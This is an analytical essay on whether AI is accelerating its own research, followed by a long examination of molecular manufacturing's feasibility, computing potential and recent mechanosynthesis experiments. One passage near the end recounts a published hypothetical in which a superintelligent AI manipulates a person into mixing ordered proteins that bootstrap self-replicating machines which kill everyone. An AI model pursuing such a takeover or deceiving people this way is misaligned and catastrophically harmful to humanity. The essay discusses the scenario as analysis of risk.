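Workers' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and an Anthropic survey from April in which the figure was about 4 times. By October, Anthropic employees in informal Slack polls put it at about 12 times for the best internal model. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence.

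Controlled experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they have become hard to run. An influential trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced programmers slower. METR (2026) updated this work in February and concluded that its new estimate of AI's benefit was probably too low, because the study was missing many of the tasks and programmers that AI would help most. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

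### The 15 percent test

Even a correct measure of today's speed-up wouldn't tell us whether progress can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues propose a test that multiplies three numbers:

1. The return to research, r. They assume that software efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so this is 1.
2. The percentage by which one extra ECI point raises research effort. This is the unknown.
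3. The number of ECI points that better software brings. They use 6.5 points for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency, or about 4.5 points per doubling.

Progress sustains itself if the product of the three numbers is above 1. With the first number at 1 and the third at 6.5, the second must be more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met this condition if switching to the newer model had made its research about 15 percent more productive.

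To estimate the actual gain, they started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and its first coding agent, and assumed that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at that point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and staff reported a fourfold uplift in the survey. Dividing the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.39, by 16 gives about 9 percent per point. The product of the three numbers is 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining progress needs.

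The result depends heavily on the growth rate of software efficiency, which is also the most disputed number in estimates of r. Throughout the table, research effort triples each year.

| Efficiency growth per year | Gain needed per ECI point | Fourfold uplift (9% per point) | Twofold uplift (4% per point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% | too weak | too weak |
| 3 times | 15% | too weak | too weak |
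| 7 times | 9% | about level | too weak |
| 10 times | 7% | strong enough | too weak |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho guesses, the loop would sustain itself. If the true uplift was only twofold, it would not, because efficiency would then have to grow about 50-fold a year. A survey of how productive people feel could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The tenfold figure also supports a self-sustaining loop only if research effort is still tripling each year. If effort is growing tenfold as well, the return to research is 1 again and the threshold goes back to 15 percent.

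The calculation probably overstates the loop's strength, for two reasons. The survey asked engineers about their own work, but research also needs chips. With labour's weight at a third, making people four times as productive raises research effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3 percent per point, which is too little to pass any row of the table. Also, the engineers were describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If Mythos Preview scores higher than Opus 4.8, the gain per point is smaller.

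However, 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If the first 10 points made engineers only 1.4 times as productive and the last 6 raised that to 4 times, the gain over those last 6 points would be about 17 percent each, which is above the threshold. So the test gives fairly good evidence that the loop wasn't self-sustaining over the whole period, but much weaker evidence about the end of it.

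### Naam's case and the evidence since

The technology writer Ramez Naam is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published in September on the economist Noah Smith's blog, Naam argues that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". Naam draws on the model by Cunningham and colleagues, but their own figures imply that it would need to be only 1.8 times stronger.

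Counting chips is enough to explain a difference of that size. With labour's weight at a third, the loop is about 5 times too weak if the uplift is fourfold and about 11 times too weak if it is twofold. So Naam's range is reasonable for anyone who thinks experiments limit research and engineers overstate how much AI helps them.

Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that keeping up the pace has taken exponentially more resources, and that researchers may need better AI just to maintain it. I find the last point the most interesting because, if ideas keep getting harder to find and companies can't keep multiplying their staff and chips, AI could help more every year and still only prevent a slowdown. Naam expects very rapid progress anyway, and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Smith is undecided about an explosion but expects AI to look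 "godlike" by 2040 either way.

Naam also argued that there were no signs of runaway acceleration. METR's assessment, published less than six weeks later, weakens that argument, at least for Anthropic. Others had underestimated the change too. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

Cotra works out how much AI must be helping researchers for overall progress to double:

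1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to speed up by more than a factor of two, perhaps by 2.5 to 3. Allowing for uncertainty about METR's estimate and AI's share of the acceleration, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software progress needs both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or 4 to 9 times.
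3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the uplift must keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, it might have to be about 10 times.

This is close to the twelvefold figure from the Slack polls, though both numbers are rough. Step 2 affects the result most. If labour's weight is a third instead of a half, labour has to increase by the cube of the factor, or 8 to 27 times. The top of that range is well above even what Anthropic's staff reported. Either labour matters more than the spending shares suggest, or AI has sped up progress by less than METR thinks.

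Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a doubled pace is also consistent with a loop too weak to sustain itself. In the 15 percent test, a tenfold uplift with labour's weight at a half would come to about 7 percent per point over 16 points, and less if the internal models are further ahead. That is below 15 percent, though the threshold would itself be about 7 percent if efficiency grows tenfold a year. METR's data can't show whether the loop is compounding, because a trend fitted to one year of scores gives an average pace. We would need to know whether the pace is rising from twofold to threefold and then fourfold.

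### Discoveries outside the companies

If AI has become much better at research, public records of discoveries should also show it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), first published in August, looked for changes in the pace of discovery in three areas. AI agents collected and analysed the data, so METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The sharpest change was in reports of software vulnerabilities, flaws that attackers could exploit. People reported 6 in the encryption library OpenSSL in all of 2025 and 39 in 2026 by early August. For the data-transfer tool cURL, the number rose from 9 to 36 by late June. Many of the new flaws are minor, however, and databases of flaws that attackers have used grew much more slowly.

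Mathematics probably accelerated as well. Monthly papers in combinatorics roughly doubled between January and July, although the count is weak evidence of their value. By August, AI had helped solve three problems from well-known lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). I think the proof makes the case for acceleration much stronger than it was in August.

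The third area, optimisation, is the most similar to improving AI software, and METR found no clear acceleration in any of its seven series. Stockfish has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6 percent faster. Gurobi, a commercial program for planning problems, improved by 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 percent in the years from 2022 to 2025. An AI system cut the record time for training a small image-recognition model by 23 percent, but earlier records in that contest had fallen by similar amounts.

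METR finds this puzzling, since AI systems have set several individual records in optimisation. One possible reason is that much less money is spent on these problems than on security. Anthropic alone committed up to $100 million in AI credits for finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and nobody spends anything like that on Stockfish. Some of the problems may also be harder for AI or have less room left for improvement.

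Secrecy is a third possibility, and it seems the most important one for AI software. Companies have good reasons to keep better training methods to themselves. Anthropic has also deliberately made its public Fable 5 model less helpful with building leading AI models, which would hold back public discoveries but not those of its own staff. The flat public record is therefore good evidence that cheap access to AI hasn't transformed optimisation in general, but weak evidence about what a company can do with its best models and a large share of its own chips.

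### What companies would have to publish

Cunningham and colleagues list the figures they would most like AI companies to release.

| Missing figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models since 2024 | Shows how fast efficiency grows, and so whether the threshold is nearer 15 or 7 percent |
| Efficiency gains measured at several model sizes | Shows whether software progress depends on ever larger training runs |
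| Research staff by role and seniority | Separates growth in research labour from growth in total headcount |
| Compute for experiments and for AI researchers, by year | Gives the weights on chips, people and AI labour |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Gives a second estimate of how fast research effort grows |
| Spending on data | Shows how much apparent software progress companies are buying |
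| Share of technical advances that AI produced | Measures AI's contribution without relying on lines of code |
| Results of people, AI and mixed teams on real training problems | Helps to measure how much each ECI point adds to research |

Anthropic has some of these figures, because METR saw estimates of algorithmic progress before the company redacted them. According to Brinsa, the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions would make METR's work harder for outsiders to verify, but defended them because the information was valuable to the company and might help rivals speed up their own research. That is a good reason to keep training methods secret, but a weaker one for withholding growth rates and spending shares, from which a competitor could learn how fast Anthropic is moving but very little about how to catch up. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for Congress to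 subpoena the company.

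## Work out what molecular manufacturing would add to computing

If a fixed stock of chips holds back the software loop, molecular manufacturing might help by producing computers that do far more per watt, and by producing far more of them, because the factories could also build more factories. Nobody has built such a factory, and scientists don't agree on whether anyone could. All its performance figures are therefore design calculations, whereas the figures for AI chips describe machines that companies have bought and run.

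### From Feynman to *Nanosystems*

The idea goes back to a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in December 1959. *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960) argued that the laws of physics don't prevent people from arranging matter atom by atom. Computers were one of his main examples. He said a machine that could recognise a face might have to be the size of the Pentagon if built from the parts of the day. It would use enormous amounts of power and be slow, because signals would take so long to cross it. He suggested wires 10 to 100 atoms thick instead.

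To make such small parts, Feynman imagined mechanical hands that build a set of hands a quarter of their size, which build another set a quarter of that size, and so on. A billion lathes at 1/4,000 scale would contain less than 2 percent of the material in one ordinary lathe, so materials would cost almost nothing. He admitted this would be "a very long and very difficult program", because the tools have to become more precise at every step.

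The engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea much further. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described "assemblers", tiny programmable machines that would bond molecules together and could build copies of themselves. His technical work followed in an MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), supervised by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he analysed friction, heat, radiation damage and error rates, and designed computers and a factory around the results.

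The factory in *Nanosystems* is a fixed installation of specialised machines. None of them can copy itself, but together they could build a second factory. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that Drexler considers this design better supported than the assemblers in *Engines of Creation*. He also calls "atom by atom" an inaccurate description, since the machines would guide reactive molecules into place instead of picking up loose atoms.

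### How the factory would work

Chemists usually mix molecules together and let them collide at random. Drexler's factory would control where each molecule reacts, to within about a tenth of a nanometre (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). The process has three stages:

1. Sorting. The factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules. Receptors, which are pockets that fit one kind of molecule, pick out the ones it needs and turn them the right way round.
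2. Bonding. Belts and rollers carry the molecules along and press each one against a workpiece at the spot where it should bond. Drexler calls these machines mills. They produce blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre across.
3. Assembly. Robot arms join the blocks into larger blocks, larger arms join those, and so on.

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) explains that the full design has ten stages of progressively larger machines. It would make an object weighing about a kilogram in about an hour. The factory would also weigh about a kilogram, so if it could make all of its own parts, it could copy itself in about an hour.

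Molecular manufacturing would need a vast number of machines working at once. Phoenix (2003) points out in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* that a single nanoscale machine can't build large products. If it placed a million atoms a second, it would take over a billion years to make one gram of diamond. Making a kilogram in an hour would take about 14 million billion arms working at that rate. Freitas estimates that one arm and its supports would weigh about as much as 100 million hydrogen atoms, so all of them together would weigh only about 2 grams.

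A million operations a second is also less extreme than it seems, since some natural enzymes process molecules almost that fast. Freitas and Merkle quote Drexler's comparison with a human arm, which is about fifty million times longer than an assembler's. Scaled for size, a million movements a second would be like a person moving an arm about once a minute. At that rate, an arm made of 8 million atoms could place its own weight in atoms in eight seconds, which is why such a factory could in principle copy itself so quickly.

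### What people usually mean by nanotechnology

Most of what companies and governments call nanotechnology is not molecular manufacturing. Hall (2024) points out in *Nanotechnology* that the US government's definition covers today's computer chips and practically all of molecular biology. Carbon nanotubes and DNA folded into shapes also count. In 2015 the government budgeted more than $1.5 billion for nanotechnology, but according to Open Philanthropy there was no focused effort to develop molecular manufacturing.

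Unlike existing nanotechnology, molecular manufacturing would be both programmable and able to work at large scale. A scanning tunnelling microscope can move single atoms on a surface, and IBM researchers once used one to spell the company's name, but it can't make a kilogram of anything. Chip factories mass-produce very small parts without controlling where each atom goes. News of progress in "nanotechnology" is therefore usually weak evidence of how close anyone is to Drexler's factory.

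### Computers made of sliding rods

Drexler's best-known computer design is mechanical. Its basic part is a knobbed rod about a nanometre wide that crosses a second rod at right angles. Depending on the first rod's position, its knob either blocks the second rod or lets it slide. This mechanism can form a logic gate, and engineers can build any digital computer from enough gates.

Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, gives the main figures for a complete processor:

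- It has a million gates and 10,000 registers, which store one bit each.
- It fits in a cube 400 nanometres wide. On the surface of an H100, one of Nvidia's AI chips, this would cover the area of about 16 transistors.
- It does about a billion operations a second.
- It uses 60 billionths of a watt.

The processor is extremely small and efficient, but it isn't fast. Current AI chips also run at one or two billion cycles a second, so a calculation whose steps have to happen in order would take at least as long as it does now. Freitas expects mechanical computers to be slower than electronic ones of similar size, because atomic nuclei are much heavier than electrons. He estimates that electronic switches could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. But rods are easier to understand and model, so Drexler could calculate their performance with more confidence. A working factory might well make better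 electronic chips instead.

By 1999 researchers had built only crude devices related to this design. In 1996 a team at IBM used a microscope tip to slide single molecules along a copper surface like the beads of an abacus. In the same year, other researchers made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across and switched it back and forth. Neither group built a computer or tested Drexler's figures for speed or energy.

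### Energy per operation

Energy matters more than size, because electricity and cooling limit how many chips a company can run. A common yardstick is the Landauer limit, the least heat a computer must give off when it erases one bit. It equals *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature, or about 3 × 10^−21 joules at room temperature.

The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips together matched about 15 million H100s and needed over 10 gigawatts, or roughly 670 watts per H100. An H100 can do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^−13 joules.

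| | Energy (joules) | Multiple of the Landauer limit |
|---|---|---|
| One rod-logic gate, one cycle (calculated) | 1.3 × 10^−23 | 1/220 |
| Erasing one bit at room temperature | 3 × 10^−21 | 1 |
| One instruction on a rod-logic processor (calculated) | 10^−16 | about 30,000 |
| One arithmetic operation on an H100 (in use) | 7 × 10^−13 | about 230 million |

The first row doesn't break any law of physics, because the limit applies only to erasing information. After a rod-logic gate produces its result, the rods slide back in reverse order and return most of their energy to the machinery that drives them. Freitas explains that the remaining losses shrink towards zero as the rods move more slowly. Registers do have to erase bits. If all 10,000 registers erased one bit every cycle, they would use about 30 billionths of a watt, half the processor's total.

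The fairer comparison is between the last two rows, which differ by a factor of about 7,000. Comparing the first row with the last would make rod logic seem 50 billion times as efficient as an H100, but one gate can't multiply two numbers.

Even this estimate is rough. The rod logic figure leaves out large memories and the energy needed to move data between processors, both of which matter a great deal in AI, but a circuit built only for arithmetic would be much more efficient than a general-purpose processor. If one operation took 1,000 gates and erased 16 bits, it would use about 6 × 10^−20 joules, roughly 10 million times less than an H100 uses, though a gain in the thousands is the safer assumption.

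Some of this gain might not need moving parts. According to Freitas, conventional designs may erase between 0.1 and 1 bit each time a gate operates. An operation with 1,000 gates would then need at least 3 × 10^−19 to 3 × 10^−18 joules, which is hundreds of thousands of times less than an H100 uses. Ordinary electronics are therefore also far from the Landauer limit, although engineers may run into other obstacles much sooner.

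### A tablespoon of processors

Packed tightly, these processors would overheat. A cubic centimetre would hold about 16 trillion of them and give off nearly a million watts. *Nanosystems* describes a cooling system of branching channels that could remove about 100,000 watts from that volume. So the designer would have to either run only about a tenth of the processors at full speed or spread them out.

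At 100,000 watts, a cubic centimetre would carry out about 10^21 instructions a second, as many as a million H100s. Matching all the AI chips in the world in January 2026 would take about 15 cubic centimetres, or one tablespoon, and 1.5 megawatts.

Memory would take up little extra room. Freitas estimates that rod-based registers could store 10 million bits in a cube a thousandth of a millimetre wide, so a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would fit in a cube about a tenth of a millimetre wide. Moving the data would be harder, because mechanical signals travel at about the speed of sound in diamond and would need a thousand clock cycles to cross one centimetre. A large AI model would probably need electrical or optical links between its processors, and their energy use could cancel much of the 7,000-fold gain.

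### How fast the number of computers could grow

The second way to get more computing power is to make more machines. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. At 2.5-fold a year, a thousandfold increase takes about seven and a half years. The record for the largest AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months according to Epoch AI (2026), but a single site can grow by taking a larger share of the world's chips.

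Factories that copy themselves could grow much faster. A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, however long each one lasts.

| Doubling time | Example | Time for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | *E. coli* bacteria in good conditions | a little over 3 hours |
| 1 hour | Drexler's factory (calculated) | 10 hours |
| 1 week | A much slower version of the factory | 10 weeks |
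| 9 months | AI chips since 2024 | about 7.5 years |
| 18 months | Moore's law, the long-run trend in computer chips | 15 years |

Bacteria show that machines made of molecules can copy themselves quickly, but they copy only themselves, in a warm solution full of nutrients. Hall, who is enthusiastic about molecular manufacturing, still warns against expecting an industrial system to double every 20 minutes, because when one part speeds up, another usually can't keep up. He raises the possibility that the whole economy might grow as fast as Moore's law. That would transform most industries, but AI chips already grow twice as fast.

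A factory also has to make all its own parts to reach these speeds. Suppose it can make 99 percent of itself but has to buy the last 1 percent, such as a control chip, from an ordinary supplier. Once any stockpile of those parts runs out, the number of factories can grow only as fast as the supplier's output, for example 2.5-fold a year. The weekly doubling time in the table is therefore an assumption about the whole supply chain, not just about how fast the arms move.

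### Power and raw materials

Suppose someone has a 1-kilogram factory that takes a week to make its own weight in products. The factory and its copies spend five weeks making more factories, which brings the total to 32 kilograms. In the sixth week, the factories make 32 kilograms of processors.

Each processor weighs about 10^−16 kilograms, so a kilogram of them would use 600 megawatts at full speed. All 32 kilograms would use about 19 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the power use of all AI computing in July 2026 at tens of gigawatts. On 19 gigawatts, the new processors would do nearly 13,000 times as many operations as the world's AI chips could in January. At 2.5-fold growth a year, the same increase would take about ten years.

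The owner would run out of electricity long before running out of processors. The factories might make solar panels, but those take much more material than processors. If panels produce 50 watts per square metre on average, 19 gigawatts requires 380 square kilometres of panels. At a kilogram per square metre, they would weigh 380,000 tonnes, and the factories would have to double about 24 more times before they could make that much in a week. The whole project would then take about seven months instead of six weeks, not counting the time to find land, get permission and connect everything.

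A thousand times more power would require covering an area the size of Japan. Copying can therefore multiply computing power very quickly at first, but then the energy supply limits growth and better efficiency helps more. Freitas reports Ralph Merkle's estimate that nearly reversible computing could cut the energy per instruction at least another hundredfold if the processors ran more slowly. The lower speed would be a serious drawback if each processor were expensive, but much less so if factories could make them by the kilogram.

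The raw materials for the processors would be cheap. Drexler's machines consist mostly of carbon in diamond-like structures, and the carbon could come from something like propane. Freitas and Merkle put the price of such materials at $0.10 to $0.50 a kilogram, so the materials for 32 kilograms of processors would cost at most about $20. This estimate excludes development, distribution and legal costs. Solar panels, cables and cooling equipment might also need metals and other elements that are harder to get.

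### Errors

A processor weighing 10^−16 kilograms contains about 5 billion atoms, and one atom in the wrong place might jam a rod. Drexler's popular account gives an error rate of one per trillion bonds, while *Nanosystems* calculates one in a million billion for a stiff arm carrying out one particular reaction.

| Chance of an error per atom | Misplaced atoms per processor |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million billion | 1 in every 200,000 processors |
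| 1 in a trillion | 1 in every 200 processors |
| 1 in a billion | 5 |
| 1 in a million | 5,000 |

At the first two rates, a factory could discard or switch off the faulty processors. At one in a billion, almost every processor would have a defect, and the design would need spare parts throughout. At one in a million, the processor would probably be unusable. The same applies to the arms and mills, since a factory that makes faulty machines would pass some of the faults on to its copies.

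Errors would also build up after manufacture, because natural radiation can break bonds and parts this small have few atoms to spare. Phoenix's factory design includes measures to keep working despite radiation damage, and *Nanosystems* relies partly on "fail-stop" mechanisms, which shut down when something goes wrong. This works well if a broken part stops cleanly. A part that keeps moving and releases reactive fragments into nearby machinery would be much harder to deal with, and calculations about single parts can't show how often that would happen in a system with trillions of them.

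## Judge whether AI could get molecular manufacturing built

Getting from Drexler's calculations to a working factory would take roughly five stages, and AI could help far more with some than with others.

| Stage | What people have achieved | What AI could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the machines | Detailed designs for arms, mills and computers | Nearly all of it |
| Simulating them | Good results for small groups of atoms, rougher ones for larger parts | Much of it, if experiments exist to check the results |
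| Making the first tools | Single-use tool molecules, and new proteins designed with AI | Choosing the molecules, more than making and testing them |
| Controlled bonding | A few kinds of reaction on very cold silicon | Reading images, positioning tools and choosing experiments |
| Machines that copy themselves | Nothing artificial that works like Drexler's factory | Mostly design, until there is a machine to test |

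AI's advantage is smaller in the lower rows of the table, where more of the work happens in a laboratory. Whether AI could get a factory built soon therefore depends on whether one is chemically possible and how much laboratory work would remain if design took almost no effort.

### What Drexler and Smalley disagreed about

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who won a Nobel Prize for discovering fullerenes, hollow cages of carbon atoms. In *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, published in Scientific American in September 2001, Smalley argued that Drexler's tiny robots would "never" arrive. Drexler replied with an open letter in April 2003. That December, the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News* printed it with three further letters in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, with an introduction by Baum (2003).

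Smalley and Drexler first disagreed about how an assembler would control atoms. Smalley assumed that it would need a tiny finger for every atom it controlled, and argued that the fingers would be too fat to fit around a reaction and too sticky to let go afterwards. Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would hold a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms would stay in place because they were already bonded to their neighbours. Smalley thought this didn't solve the problem, since several atoms in the molecule would still need guiding during the reaction.

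Drexler had cited enzymes and ribosomes, which carry out precise chemistry in cells, as examples of machines that work without fingers. Smalley agreed that they can do precise chemistry, but said they work only in water, where they can't make silicon, steel or most other materials that modern technology needs. Drexler replied that his factory would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors and positioning arms instead of the water and random motion that cells rely on.

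In his last letter, Smalley made the more careful claim that a robot arm could certainly push two molecules together and make them react, but that the reaction would usually be the wrong one. He expected the list of reactions that worked reliably to be "very, very short". Drexler had already argued that engineers could choose different molecules, positions or products if a reaction went wrong, and that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. Drexler expected machines to carry out a million steps a second as reliably as a computer switches its circuits.

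Smalley also asked how the machine would detect errors and replace damaged parts. Drexler pointed to the computers, conveyors and spare components that ordinary factories use.

Drexler was right to reject Smalley's objection about fingers, because Smalley had attacked a design that Drexler didn't propose. Neither had much evidence about how many reactions would be reliable. Drexler relied on calculations, and Smalley on a chemist's experience of how easily reactions go wrong.

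### The 2006 review

Congress had meanwhile asked for an independent opinion. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), part of a review of US nanotechnology research, first considered self-assembly, in which molecules moving at random join into ordered structures. This already worked for materials and simple devices. But self-assembly can't correct errors, so the chance of a fault grows with the number of parts, and beyond some level of complexity almost every product is faulty.

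The committee found that Drexler's arguments for his proposed factories used accepted science but were hard to evaluate, because many of the main ideas hadn't been demonstrated. A computer model could show that a structure would be stable without showing how to build it, and building it would take tools that didn't yet exist. The committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict which reactions such a factory could perform, or how fast, accurate and efficient it would be. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

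It compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and to studies of space elevators. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years after Tsiolkovsky's paper, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison doesn't settle whether molecular manufacturing will be built.

### Placing atoms with probe tips

A scanning tunnelling microscope moves a very sharp needle over a surface and measures a tiny electric current between them. By the time of the review, researchers had been using such needles to move atoms for more than 15 years. In the 1990s a group at the University of Illinois removed chosen hydrogen atoms from a silicon surface with an electric current. Others later used this method to put single phosphorus atoms at chosen places in silicon, and in 2000 a team carried out every step of a simple chemical reaction with a needle. But the exact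 shape of a metal needle's tip is often uncertain and can change during an experiment, which makes it hard to repeat the same reaction.

CBN Nano Technologies, a Canadian company, has found a way around this. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a microscope that reverses the usual arrangement, with a flat silicon chip as the moving part and tall molecules standing on the surface below as the needles. Every molecule of one type has the same structure, and each can be used both to image the chip and to react with it.

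Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, used these molecules to add carbon. They worked in a vacuum at 4 degrees above absolute zero:

1. They covered the silicon chip with hydrogen, then removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive spot.
2. They found a tool molecule that was standing upright and knocked off the iodine atom that capped it. This exposed a reactive pair of carbon atoms.
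3. They lined up the tool with the spot, switched off the voltage and brought the two together in steps of 0.05 nanometres, taking a picture after each step.
4. When the picture changed, they moved to a fresh tool molecule and used it to inspect the result.

They repeated this to arrange nine carbon pairs in an X. They also added a second pair to one already in place, making a chain of four carbon atoms. In a longer sequence, they placed two pairs side by side and extended both. The table gives the success rates, along with two results for removing atoms.

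| Operation | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a hydrogen atom | 27 of 28 | 96% |
| Placing a carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair to four atoms | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other pair | 27 of 32 | 84% |
| Removing a silicon atom with a redesigned tool | 163 of 163 | 100% |

The hydrogen figure comes from Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview for people interested in cryonics, who hope such technology will one day repair frozen patients. The silicon figure comes from Blue, Morin and colleagues' *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026). On bare silicon, their original tool left its pair of carbon atoms behind in only 54 percent of attempts, and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. They replaced the germanium atom at its centre with carbon, to hold the carbon pair more tightly, and shortened its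 legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom every time, even at 77 degrees above absolute zero. They used it to cut an L shape about ten atoms in size, and removed a stray atom that one step had left behind.

These results fall far short of what a factory would need. If the four carbon steps in the table succeed independently and nobody repairs mistakes, the eight-atom pattern comes out right about 70 percent of the time. A hundred steps at 97 percent each would all succeed only about once in 20 tries. Even 163 successes out of 163 are compatible with a true failure rate of around 2 percent. An error rate of one in a billion would still leave about five misplaced atoms in each of Drexler's tiny processors, and the lowest carbon error rate in the table is tens of millions of times higher. Checking and repairing each step could correct some of these errors, but it would slow the work. Each tool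 molecule delivers its carbon only once, and nobody has yet shown how to reload one.

Every scientist on these papers works or has worked for CBN, which holds patents on the methods and keeps most of the silicon data private. Biostasis lists independent replication as still to come.

Even so, the experiments answer part of Smalley's objection. In a vacuum, without water, enzymes or fingers, pushing a molecule against a chosen spot can produce the intended reaction more than nine times out of ten. Biostasis seems right to conclude that fat and sticky fingers were design problems and not fundamental barriers, at least in these limited systems. But Smalley's more careful claim stands for now, because the list of reliable reactions is short. Drexler's million steps a second is even further off, since the company's scientists stop to take a picture after every small movement.

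### The dead end that wasn't quite dead

Three years before these results, this line of research seemed to have ended. In *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023), a physicist who writes as titotal and works on computer simulations at this scale looked into what had happened to the Nanofactory Collaboration, a project that Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. The project had planned to master controlled bonding, build complex structures and run many machines in parallel by 2023, and to have commercial factories by 2030.

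Nearly all its published work was theoretical. One study simulated a tool for putting a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool failed four times out of five with a germanium tip and every time with a silicon tip. A later paper used a more advanced simulation and found that the germanium version always worked, which titotal finds hard to believe. The simulations also showed that two of the tools would fuse if their tips met, and that a tool could ruin itself by picking up hydrogen from its neighbour.

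Only one laboratory, Philip Moriarty's group at the University of Nottingham, tried the experiments. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurry images. When a microscope tip loses its shape on silicon, researchers can often restore it by pressing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group had to move the tip to a piece of metal, repair it there and move it back. The group then turned to silicon and flipped a tiny mechanical switch with the tip, but it never deposited carbon on diamond.

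titotal concluded that research on diamond machinery was "fairly dead" and that factories like Drexler's were at least 60 years away at the current pace, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts had certainly been too optimistic. In 1995 Drexler gave 2015 as a rough date, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

However, the published record was misleading, because research was continuing when titotal was writing but had mostly not appeared in papers. According to a short biography in Somewhereville's *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, one of CBN's scientists joined its predecessor in 2008 to work with two leading proponents of diamond-like nanotechnology. The company mostly filed patents instead of publishing, according to *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) on Somewhereville, the same scientist's website. Its first experimental paper appeared in August 2025.

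The rest of titotal's case has held up better. CBN succeeded on silicon, not diamond, which fits Moriarty's experience of the two materials. The company also took about 17 years to get from its early days to its first experimental paper. A company with AI researchers might work much faster, but anyone who expects a factory within a year or two has to explain how most of those 17 years could be cut.

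### Starting from proteins

In Yudkowsky's 2022 post *AGI Ruin*, a superintelligent AI starts with proteins instead of microscopes. It designs them, emails the DNA sequences to a company that makes proteins to order, and persuades someone to mix the results in a beaker. The proteins assemble themselves into a simple factory, which builds stronger machines that can copy themselves. Yudkowsky calls these "diamondoid bacteria" and imagines them spreading through the air and killing everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, so a real one might find a more effective method.

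In 1981 Drexler proposed that people would first learn to design proteins, then use them to build machinery that could position reactive molecules. Cells already make proteins with every atom in its proper place, so nobody would have to build the first tools atom by atom.

Designing new proteins proved very hard for about 40 years. In a March 2024 article, now titled *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler argued that AI had removed this obstacle. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shape a protein folds into. Other AI systems generate new proteins much as image generators produce pictures.

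DNA is another possible building material. Researchers can fold it into boxes, spheres and flasks, and one team built a DNA device that attacked tumours in mice. Brevix's *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an anonymous newsletter, reports new rules for folding DNA structures faster and with fewer failures, and software for designing structures about a thousandth of a millimetre across. These advances would help build frames and hold parts in place, but they don't provide a way to make the stiff, diamond-like materials in Drexler's factory.

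Most of the remaining difficulty is in getting from soft machines to stiff ones. Proteins usually work in water at ordinary temperatures, where everything jostles about, whereas CBN's reactions need an almost perfect vacuum and extreme cold. titotal doubts that a wobbly biological machine would hold a reactive tool better than a computer-controlled microscope does. Drexler proposes going through several generations of materials and machines, each giving more control than the last. Smalley's question about water therefore applies to the first machines on this route, even if it doesn't apply to the last.

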